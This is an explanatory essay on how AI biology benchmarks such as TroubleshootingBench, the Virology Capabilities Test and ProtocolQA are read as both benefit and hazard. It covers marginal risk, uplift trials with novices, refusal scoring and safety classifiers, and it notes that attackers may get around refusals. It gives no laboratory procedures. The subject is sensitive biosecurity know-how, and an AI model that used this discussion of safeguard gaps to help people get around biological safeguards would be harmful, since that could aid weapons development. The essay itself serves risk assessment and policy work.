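# When one AI capability score counts as both a benefit and a hazard

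## How one test result comes to count twice

AI developers test their models before release, and some of the skills they test for are as useful to an attacker as to a scientist. A model that can work out why a laboratory experiment failed would help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to grow a pathogen. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. The test gives one score for both uses, so developers and governments have to assess it as both a benefit and a hazard. Their conclusions determine who gets the model and with what restrictions.

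One such score appears in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI released with the model in September 2026. The test, TroubleshootingBench, is based on 52 laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) that PhD scientists had used themselves and wrote down for the test. The scientists added realistic mistakes to the protocols, described the failed results, and asked what had gone wrong. Astra answered 48.44% of the 156 questions correctly. Twelve other PhD scientists took the same test, and their 80th-percentile score, roughly that of the third-best scorer, was 36.4%.

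Suppose a drug company that loses weeks of skilled labour to failed experiments sees this number. It would want the model, which did better than most of the PhDs who sat the test at explaining why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, an announcement for a specialised biology model, presents the ability measured by a similar laboratory test as help for working scientists, and it names the drugmaker Novo Nordisk as a partner.

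The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has its own troubleshooting questions. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute granted that such skills could speed up research, but it also concluded that some of the barriers that keep risky research in the hands of trained specialists are eroding. It was judging results on different questions, nine months before Astra, but the same reasoning applies to Astra's score.

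### The terms

Biologists used the term *dual-use* long before chatbots existed. It means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, with no clear line between the two. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe decades of work by scientists on which research deserves the label. They think researchers can do almost all biology at minimal risk to society, but that a few limited areas could cause large-scale harm. Troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment or program failed and how to fix it, is hard to classify this way because experiments fail in every laboratory, whatever its area of research.

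A *capability score* is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model completes correctly, like Astra's 48.44%. The test's designers choose what counts as correct. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes LifeSciBench, a set of research tasks in which a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the marks. An answer that fails by this standard can still be useful to a scientist.

Refusals complicate the score further, because developers train their models to decline some dangerous-sounding requests, and a model that declines a test question gets no mark even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second figure from the same run, which counts every refusal as a success. This raises Astra's score from 48.44% to 63.46% on TroubleshootingBench, and from 63.33% to 90% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. The drug company should care about the lower figure,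 since a refused answer doesn't help a scientist, but the security agency should care about the higher one, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

All of this appears in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes at release to report a model's test results and safeguards. Developers compare the results with a *threshold*, a level of capability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger protection. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology, meaning that it might give real help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. The 36.4% mark is only an indicator that a model may be near that level, and indicators can conflict. On ProtocolQA, a similar test with 108 questions about well-known published procedures, Astra scored 41.36%, below the expert mark of 54%. It did better than the experts on obscure procedures but worse on familiar ones,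 which is strange if both tests measure one skill.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A score describes only the model, so a high-scoring model may give little uplift to somebody who already knows the answers.

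*Safeguards* are any measures that limit harmful use. One is refusal training. Another is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects requests or answers in a restricted area and blocks or reroutes them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that watched the inputs and outputs of its Claude Opus 4 models in real time and blocked a narrow class of biological information. A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a vaccine researcher's ordinary question about growing cells. *Trusted access* means releasing a capability only to people or organisations the developer has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a biology model open only to approved organisations that can show a legitimate research purpose and good security.

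### Two chains of inference

Nobody values a test score for itself. People value or fear what they think follows from it, and the reasoning goes in steps.

| Benefit | Hazard | Same link? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the test | Score on the test | Yes |
| Success on real tasks | Success on real tasks | Largely |
| A scientist's gain | An attacker's uplift | No |
| Public benefit | Harm | No |

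The move from the score to success on real tasks is common to both chains, and this has a consequence that people arguing about benchmarks tend to miss. If written questions about failed experiments turn out to be a poor guide to work at the bench, then the drug company has overpaid and the security agency has worried too much, for one and the same reason. A critic can't call the test unrealistic when it counts as a hazard and then cite it as proof of usefulness. (The critic could argue that the tested protocols resemble drug research more than weapons work. That is a better objection, but it needs evidence about the tasks.)

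After that, the benefit and hazard chains differ in access and intent. A company scientist can sign a contract and pass an identity check, while an attacker has to pass the same check under false pretences, steal an account, or settle for a model that anyone can download. Intent determines how many people are on each side. Most people who ask why their cell culture died are trying to keep cells alive. The hazard chain requires someone who means harm, and Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact events.

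The drug company and the attacker also differ in their resources. The company already has equipment, reagents and experienced staff. Pannu and colleagues point out that an attacker with a competent plan still needs sophisticated equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. TroubleshootingBench aims to test tacit knowledge, so a high score is some evidence that this barrier is getting lower, but no evidence about the equipment. Equipment may be getting easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic cites falling prices for synthetic DNA and standardised laboratory kits.

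Defences act on the last link of the hazard chain. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and health services can prepare for outbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period for such preparation after defenders learn of a capability and before attackers can cheaply use it. The last link of the benefit chain is also slow, since a promising drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Some of the scientists who benefit from a model work on vaccines and disease surveillance, and their progress makes a successful attack less harmful.

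### Small gains and long projects

A score measures the success rate on single questions, but drug programmes and attacks both involve many steps. OpenAI notes, in setting a threshold for one of its protein tests, that errors compound across the steps of a biological project, so a low success rate on one step can limit the whole project's chance of success.

The usual way to model this is to treat each step as a separate coin toss with a weighted coin. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, do so in a method for estimating biological risk. If a project has $n$ steps, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of how the others went, the chance that all of them succeed is

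$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}$$

Now suppose a model raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Steps in the project | Success at 0.5 per step | Success at 0.7 per step | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 29 |

The one-step task becomes 40 percent more likely to succeed, while the five-step project's chance of success rises more than fivefold, from about 3 percent to about 17 percent. A modest improvement on a benchmark can therefore greatly change what people can finish. The formula doesn't depend on a project's purpose, so a five-step vaccine project gains exactly as much as a five-step attack. It is natural to read the result as a warning about attacks because they have many steps, but so do plenty of honest research projects, and no one can tell from the score alone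 which side gains more.

Facts from outside the test can help separate the benefit from the hazard. Suppose four of the steps stay as they are and the fifth is getting the materials. The drug company is certain to get them, so its chance of success rises from 6.25% to 24%. For an attacker with a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting them, it rises from about 0.06% to 0.24%. Both become nearly four times as likely to succeed, but the company gains almost 18 percentage points and the attacker less than a fifth of one point. Whether that small rise is tolerable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

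The assumption of independent steps is also a strong one, because people notice failures and try again. If the worker can spot a failed step and repeat it once, the higher success rate per step raises the five-step project's chance of success from about 24% to about 62%. That is a factor of 2.6, compared with more than fivefold without retries. One error can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on multi-step computer tasks in which one departure from the normal course was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next action would also depart from it.

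*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker completes one kind of network intrusion. Multiplying the success probabilities of the phases gives 0.084. Evidence from a test of the full chain gives 0.60, about seven times as much, and the paper leaves the gap as an open question. The formula is therefore useful for showing why length matters, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular project will work.

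### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that explains a failed experiment no better than a free rival adds little risk, however high it scores. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total amount, and note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Uplift is how much a model helps one person with one task, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and what would happen if they succeeded.

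A change in risk should be expressed as a difference, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill so many people that a 5% rise would mean many extra deaths, while a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would mean hardly any.

Choosing the baseline to subtract is harder. Williams and colleagues list several possibilities, among them human performance, the world as it was in 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In an invented example, the yearly chance of some attack was 1% before modern AI, existing models have raised it to 1.4%, and a new release would make it 1.5%. The risk would then be half a percentage point higher than before modern AI, but only a tenth of a point higher than with existing models. Both figures are correct, and a developer who wants to release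 the model will prefer the second. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which kind of baseline they use.

Comparing a new model with existing ones is the right way to decide on a single release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the added risk as minimal if the model merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Withholding such a model would deprive honest users of some benefit while barely hindering attackers. But the baseline moves with each release. Five more releases like the one in the example would bring the yearly chance to 2%, double where it started, even though none would add more than a tenth of a percentage point. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*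 (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially, so someone also has to keep track of the total.

Benefit should be measured against the same baseline as hazard. If scientists already have a model nearly as good, the new one adds little for them. A developer who measures hazard against competitors' models but benefit against a world without AI overstates the benefit relative to the hazard.

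### What a full weighing would need

One of the better-known frameworks for marginal risk comes from Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists its six steps: identify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, gather evidence of marginal risk, ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. All six concern risk. Weighing a release also means assessing its benefits, which would require at least the following.

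1. The number and kind of users. Ten thousand biologists and ten thousand curious teenagers would get very different things out of Astra, and an expert may gain less than a novice because the expert has less to learn.
2. The size of the benefit: how much more often projects succeed, or how much sooner, and what a success is worth to the public.
3. The chance and severity of misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies and case studies without AI, then estimates what AI adds. For catastrophes there is little history to start from.
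4. The effect of safeguards on both groups, meaning the share of attackers they stop and the share of honest work they block through false positives.
5. What is already available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

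A rough formula shows where the score enters:

$$\text{net effect} \approx U\,G\,\Delta_U\,(1-f)\;-\;A\,H\,\Delta_A\,(1-s)$$

Here $U$ is the number of honest projects, $G$ is the value of a success, and $f$ is the share of the gain that false positives destroy. $A$ is the number of attempted attacks, $H$ is the harm a successful one does, and $s$ is the share of the attackers' gain that safeguards prevent. The two $\Delta$ terms are the increases in the chance of success, for projects and for attacks, over what people could manage with the tools they already have. A higher score tends to raise both $\Delta$ terms, which makes both halves of the sum larger but doesn't show which half is bigger.

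The hazard is especially hard to estimate. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that general-purpose models can supply laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The report also stressed substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because practical barriers to making an effective weapon remain.

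## The Virology Capabilities Test and what its scores can show

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. SecureBio's scientists wanted to know how well a model could replace the experienced colleague a virologist consults when an experiment fails. Developers adopted the test quickly. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reviewed the biological safety testing of eight AI companies and listed VCT among the three public benchmarks that appeared most often in their latest system cards.

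### How SecureBio built the test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 working virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. All had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer them by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 221 questions with an image and 101 with only text.

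SecureBio deliberately left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that the team judged too hazardous to include. The test covers virology with dual-use potential and some closely related methods. A company that doesn't work with viruses therefore learns fairly little from a score about its own research, and a security agency has to infer how a model would do on the most dangerous techniques from how it does on related ones.

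Laboratories use every technique in the test daily for beneficial research, and SecureBio states that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, similarly treats VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

A test taker can answer in free text, which an evaluator marks against a rubric, or pick the one correct option from a list. SecureBio recommends a third format, multiple response, in which the test taker must select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. It used this format for the human experts. Epoch AI notes that multiple response was harder for models than either of the other formats.

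Scores look low partly because the test gives no partial credit. Suppose a question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then $q^5$.

| Chance of judging one statement correctly | Chance of getting the whole question right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
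| 85% | 44% |
| 91% | 62% |

The number of statements is hypothetical, but the last three results are close to the real scores of human virologists, the best model in early 2025 and one of the best models now. On these assumptions, the virologists judge about three in four statements correctly, and the newest model about nine in ten. That difference is big, though it seems much less dramatic than the difference between their scores of 22% and 61%.

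### The scores since 2025

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. They hadn't helped to write or review the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test's release. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the full test. It beat 94% of the experts when SecureBio compared it with each one on the questions that expert had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, so the public had been using models with this skill for over a year before anyone published the comparison.

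The answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that specialists did so badly in their own fields because an individual expert is worse than expected at finding that consensus, whereas models have learned it from papers, online forums and patents. This is plausible, since virologists in real laboratories ask several colleagues before they change an experiment. The answer key may also contain mistakes. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it, and wherever the models are right, their scores understate their ability.

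The human scores are also a reason not to treat VCT as a measure of who can do virology. People who score 22% on it grow viruses professionally, while o3, which scores twice as high, can't do physical lab work. AI Frontiers draws a related conclusion about company policies. If a developer sets its threshold for concern above the best current model, a virologist who has the skills to do harm would fall below it and count as no cause for concern.

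In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, gives the most recent results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to pass with shortcuts. The expert baseline is now 21.6%.

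SecureBio has built three more tests of this kind, all text-only. They cover material both less and more sensitive than VCT's, from everyday laboratory methods to pathogens of special concern.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5's score | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology with dual-use potential | 52.0% | About 3 points higher |
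| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens that experts judged a high concern for misuse | 64.7% | Slightly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods essential to any molecular biology laboratory | 56.2% | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | Lower |

The test on human pathogens partly fills the gap that SecureBio left in VCT. GPT-5.5 beat all the human experts on this test as well, so the results don't support the hope that models do well on ordinary virology but poorly on the pathogens that matter most for security. A skill that extends from routine methods to high-concern pathogens is fully dual-use. The model's score of 64.7% doesn't show that it is better at dangerous work than at routine work, because the questions on this test may be easier.

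SecureBio obtained the 61% from a version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off, and excluded any question the model refused. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge, which may be more than an ordinary customer can access. If a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 42 of the other 70 right, it scores 42% when refusals count as wrong. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio did, gives 60%, and counting them as successes, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, gives 72%.

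Corrected scores also become unreliable when a model refuses many questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test, but it refused over 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may not have been typical. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT, so this problem doesn't affect its 52.0% score.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the three-point gain, because SecureBio runs each model at least ten times and the margin it gives for GPT-5.5 is only 0.3 points. But that margin covers repeated attempts at the same 322 questions. With a different set of 322 similar questions, a score near 61% could easily shift by two or three points. Scores rose on some of the other tests and fell on others. SecureBio concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra is not a distinct step up in biology, which seems right. The longer trend is much clearer, with the best score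 rising from 43.8% to about 61% in a little over a year and a half.

Figures from different documents also may not be directly comparable, because they can cover different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results only for the text questions, on which experts score 21.1%. It also counts 279 questions in the full benchmark, while SecureBio counts 322.

### What the test's makers concluded

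In their announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety call expert-level troubleshooting "inherently dual-use". They therefore want the help that models give to be controlled in the way dual-use research already is. Legitimate researchers and institutions would keep access, with additional oversight. Public models would not give expert guidance on the methods most suited to causing mass harm. SecureBio's example is detailed instructions for growing organisms that require either of the two highest levels of laboratory containment.

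AI Frontiers lists the strict controls that researchers must go through before working with such organisms: facility certification, security clearances, specialised training and continuing medical surveillance. A chatbot account requires none of these. The commentary proposes two levels of access, an early form of what developers now call trusted access. Filters would be on by default, and researchers could have them removed through a vetting process.

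The argument for such controls assumes that the troubleshooting skill VCT measures would apply equally well to the most hazardous methods. SecureBio reasoned that it would, but left those methods out of the test. The later results on human pathogens make that assumption much more plausible than it was in 2025. AI Frontiers goes further and claims that public models raise the risk from biological weapons "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people now have access to skills that a few hundred top virologists used to have. That conclusion is too hasty because it equates access to good answers with the whole of a virologist's ability, although the same commentary accepts that no free model could take somebody without expertise all the way to releasing a virus.

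One might also object that a person has to know a lot of virology before they can ask a detailed question about a failed experiment. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that VCT covers the problems on which people are then most likely to fail without an experienced guide. This may be true, but a test of models can't confirm a claim about people. Trials with people have given mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group on computer-based biology tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices incorrect advice.

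The benefit was also slow to arrive. SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model as good as the best ones on VCT would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But when it asked whether they used such models in their work, all of them said no.

### ProtocolQA and the attacker who can look things up

VCT's makers had misuse in mind from the start, whereas ProtocolQA began as a measure of usefulness. It is part of LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, which the research organisation FutureHouse built to test whether models could be good assistants to biologists. Other parts of LAB-Bench cover reading figures and working with DNA sequences. The questions aren't especially dangerous, but developers needed tests for their safety reports and this benchmark was available. Anthropic included parts of LAB-Bench in its biological risk testing of Claude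 Opus 4, and OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA as open-ended questions for the same purpose. When the funder Open Philanthropy asked for better tests of catastrophic risks, it complained that models' scores on LAB-Bench were close to the maximum and that the benchmark was perhaps not difficult enough to be relevant.

Epoch AI has two objections to using ProtocolQA as a hazard test. The first is that models have to find errors deliberately added to public protocols, and it is unclear how well these resemble the mistakes people really make. In a laboratory, the written protocol is often fine, and the trouble comes from a contaminated reagent or an unsteady hand. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes the same point about such tests in general. The ability to find added errors may overlap with the ability to help a user whose experiment has failed, but it isn't direct evidence of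 it.

Epoch AI also objects that the correct protocol is public, so an attacker who has both versions can find the difference by comparing them, without help from AI.

This second objection is a good one, and it partly applies to the benefit too. A scientist who follows a published method can look it up just as easily, so for routine work a high ProtocolQA score is little evidence of either benefit or hazard. But scientists also develop new methods, which requires skill at working without a correct version to consult. An attacker who copies known work needs that skill less. The objection therefore weakens ProtocolQA more as a hazard test than as a test of usefulness, which was its original purpose.

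VCT largely avoids both objections. Its questions are about real problems, drawn from experiments that virologists did. Looking up the answers doesn't work either. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and specialists with internet access still got only about a fifth of the rest right. For reasons like these, Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench.

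Some of the criticism does apply to VCT. The information behind its answers was never secret. If SecureBio is right about how models answer the questions, that information was scattered across papers and forums, and people lacked the ability to find it and put it together. A model that supplies this ability adds a lot compared with a search engine, but it adds little marginal risk now that several other models supply it too.

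A VCT question is also tidier than a real failed experiment, because the virologist who wrote it has already decided which facts to mention and which image to show. The multiple-response format also includes the correct statements among the options. Batalis compares this to asking for the capital of Laos, which many people couldn't name unprompted but could pick from a list that also has London, Paris and Rome on it. A trained scientist whose cells have died knows roughly what to report, while a novice may leave out the one observation that matters. So a VCT score is probably a better guide to what a model can do for a professional than for an amateur.

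No written test can measure manual skill or access to equipment, the obstacles that sceptics about AI-assisted weapons emphasise most. Epoch AI thinks these sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. If they are right, fewer steps need an expert, and expert troubleshooting matters less than VCT's makers suppose, at least for the simplest attacks.

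Epoch AI's overall judgement is that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds very little risk, while a good result is ambiguous. It found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, because the tests could no longer rule out that danger. The tests are limited in the same way as evidence of benefit, since a bad result suggests that a model would add little benefit but a good result doesn't establish that it would add much.

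### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes a benchmark as saturated when models' scores converge within a narrow range, so that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is easily confused with beating human experts. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic called VCT saturated because the model's score exceeded the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%, and found it implausible that errors in the questions could explain the entire gap between that score and 100%.

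Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models through eight biology tests, ten times each. On the text questions of VCT the best score had more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025, and on ProtocolQA it had more than doubled. Three of the other tests showed signs of saturation. To compare tests of different difficulty, Justen calculated how far a model had come on the way from the experts' score to a perfect one:

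$$\text{share of the distance} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{experts}}{1 - \text{experts}}$$

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of textbook knowledge that has hazardous uses.

| Test and model | Model's score | Experts' score | Share of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, o1 | 87% | 60% | 68% |
| ProtocolQA, o3 | 78% | 79% | −5% |
| VCT, o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% | 28% |
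| VCT, GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | 21.6% | 50% |

Models can still score higher on VCT, but comparing them with human experts no longer measures their progress once they outscore every expert. The leading models' scores are also close together now, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart and GPT-6 Astra about three points below. This may be the start of saturation, or the scores may be close only because the companies released the models at around the same time.

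### Which questions still tell models apart

An average score treats all questions alike, although some are harder than others and some are better at separating strong test takers from weak ones. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from human testing, takes this into account. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test taker together, from the full record of who got what right. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

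$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With $a = 2$, a model one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and one three units above does so 99.8% of the time.

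Abilities and difficulties are both unknown at the start, so a computer looks for the combination that best fits the recorded answers. If only the models that do well elsewhere can solve a question, the method rates it as hard and sharp. A correct answer to a sharp question raises a model's estimated ability more than a correct answer to a blunt one, so two models with the same total on the same questions can get different ability estimates.

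How much a question reveals about a model's ability depends on $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. This value is greatest when $P$ is one half. A question that a model answers correctly half the time provides about 25 times as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating question that it answers correctly 99% of the time. Questions that no model can answer are just as uninformative.

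The method can make tests much shorter. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks. A shorter biology test would also have fewer sensitive questions to keep secret.

In August 2026 the research organisation RAND applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, but that some still distinguish between models. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks.

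This is a good reason to distrust small changes in an average. On a test with 100 questions, there might be 60 that every model can answer and 10 that none can. If a new model then raises the best score from 75 to 85, the share of the remaining 30 questions solved rises from half to five in six. That change is serious if those 30 questions cover the problems that used to stop an attacker, but they may equally cover the problems that used to stop a vaccine researcher.

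We can't tell from the statistics which of these it is. Item response theory measures how hard a question is for AI models, and a hard question isn't necessarily dangerous. A question can also look hard because its answer key is wrong, or because many models refuse to answer it and the evaluator marks refusals as failures. Ellison and colleagues combined the method with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks so that they could connect difficulty with risk. That connection depends on expert judgement about what an attacker would find difficult.

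There is also some doubt about the method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard estimates. A school exam may have many thousands of candidates who learned separately, but there are far fewer leading AI models, and several are successive versions from the same company, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

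## Trials of whether AI help improves people's laboratory work

To measure uplift, researchers give some people an AI model, leave others with only the internet, and assign both groups the same tasks. Two studies from February 2026 did this with novices in biology. Novices with AI did far better than those without on tasks at a computer, but they were no more likely to complete the whole task in a laboratory.

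### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through written questions over two months, with AI for one task and without it for the next. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did a single long coding task, either with or without AI.

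The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including VCT. Participants had an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest virology exercise. The AI group could use several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. The control group had ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off.

Participants without AI got about 5% of the answers right, and participants with AI got over 17%, a large gain of about three and a half times. The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds grow faster than chances do. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and a 17% chance means odds of about 1 to 5, so the odds roughly quadruple.

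| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. These comparisons somewhat favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the control group had as much time as the AI group, so extra time can't explain the difference between those two groups.

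The novices often scored lower than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices presumably did worse because they wrote poor prompts, chose the weaker of two models, or overruled correct answers. About 83% of the AI users tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

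The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can achieve more together on open-ended problems. However, the result is weak evidence because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

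AI made no clear difference on the 13-hour virology exercise, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Both groups received the paper the exercise was based on. The researchers suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which models are good at. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks came from finding the right source, and a scientist who already knows the literature would gain less.

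Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many of the tasks were questions about practical laboratory problems, and a safeguard that blocked those would also block many ordinary scientists.

### Novices at the bench

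Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the same question with real cells and DNA in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After all the participants took a four-hour course on using models, the researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Participants then worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

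The AI group had access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured help from models less restricted than the ones the public used.

The five tasks were to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

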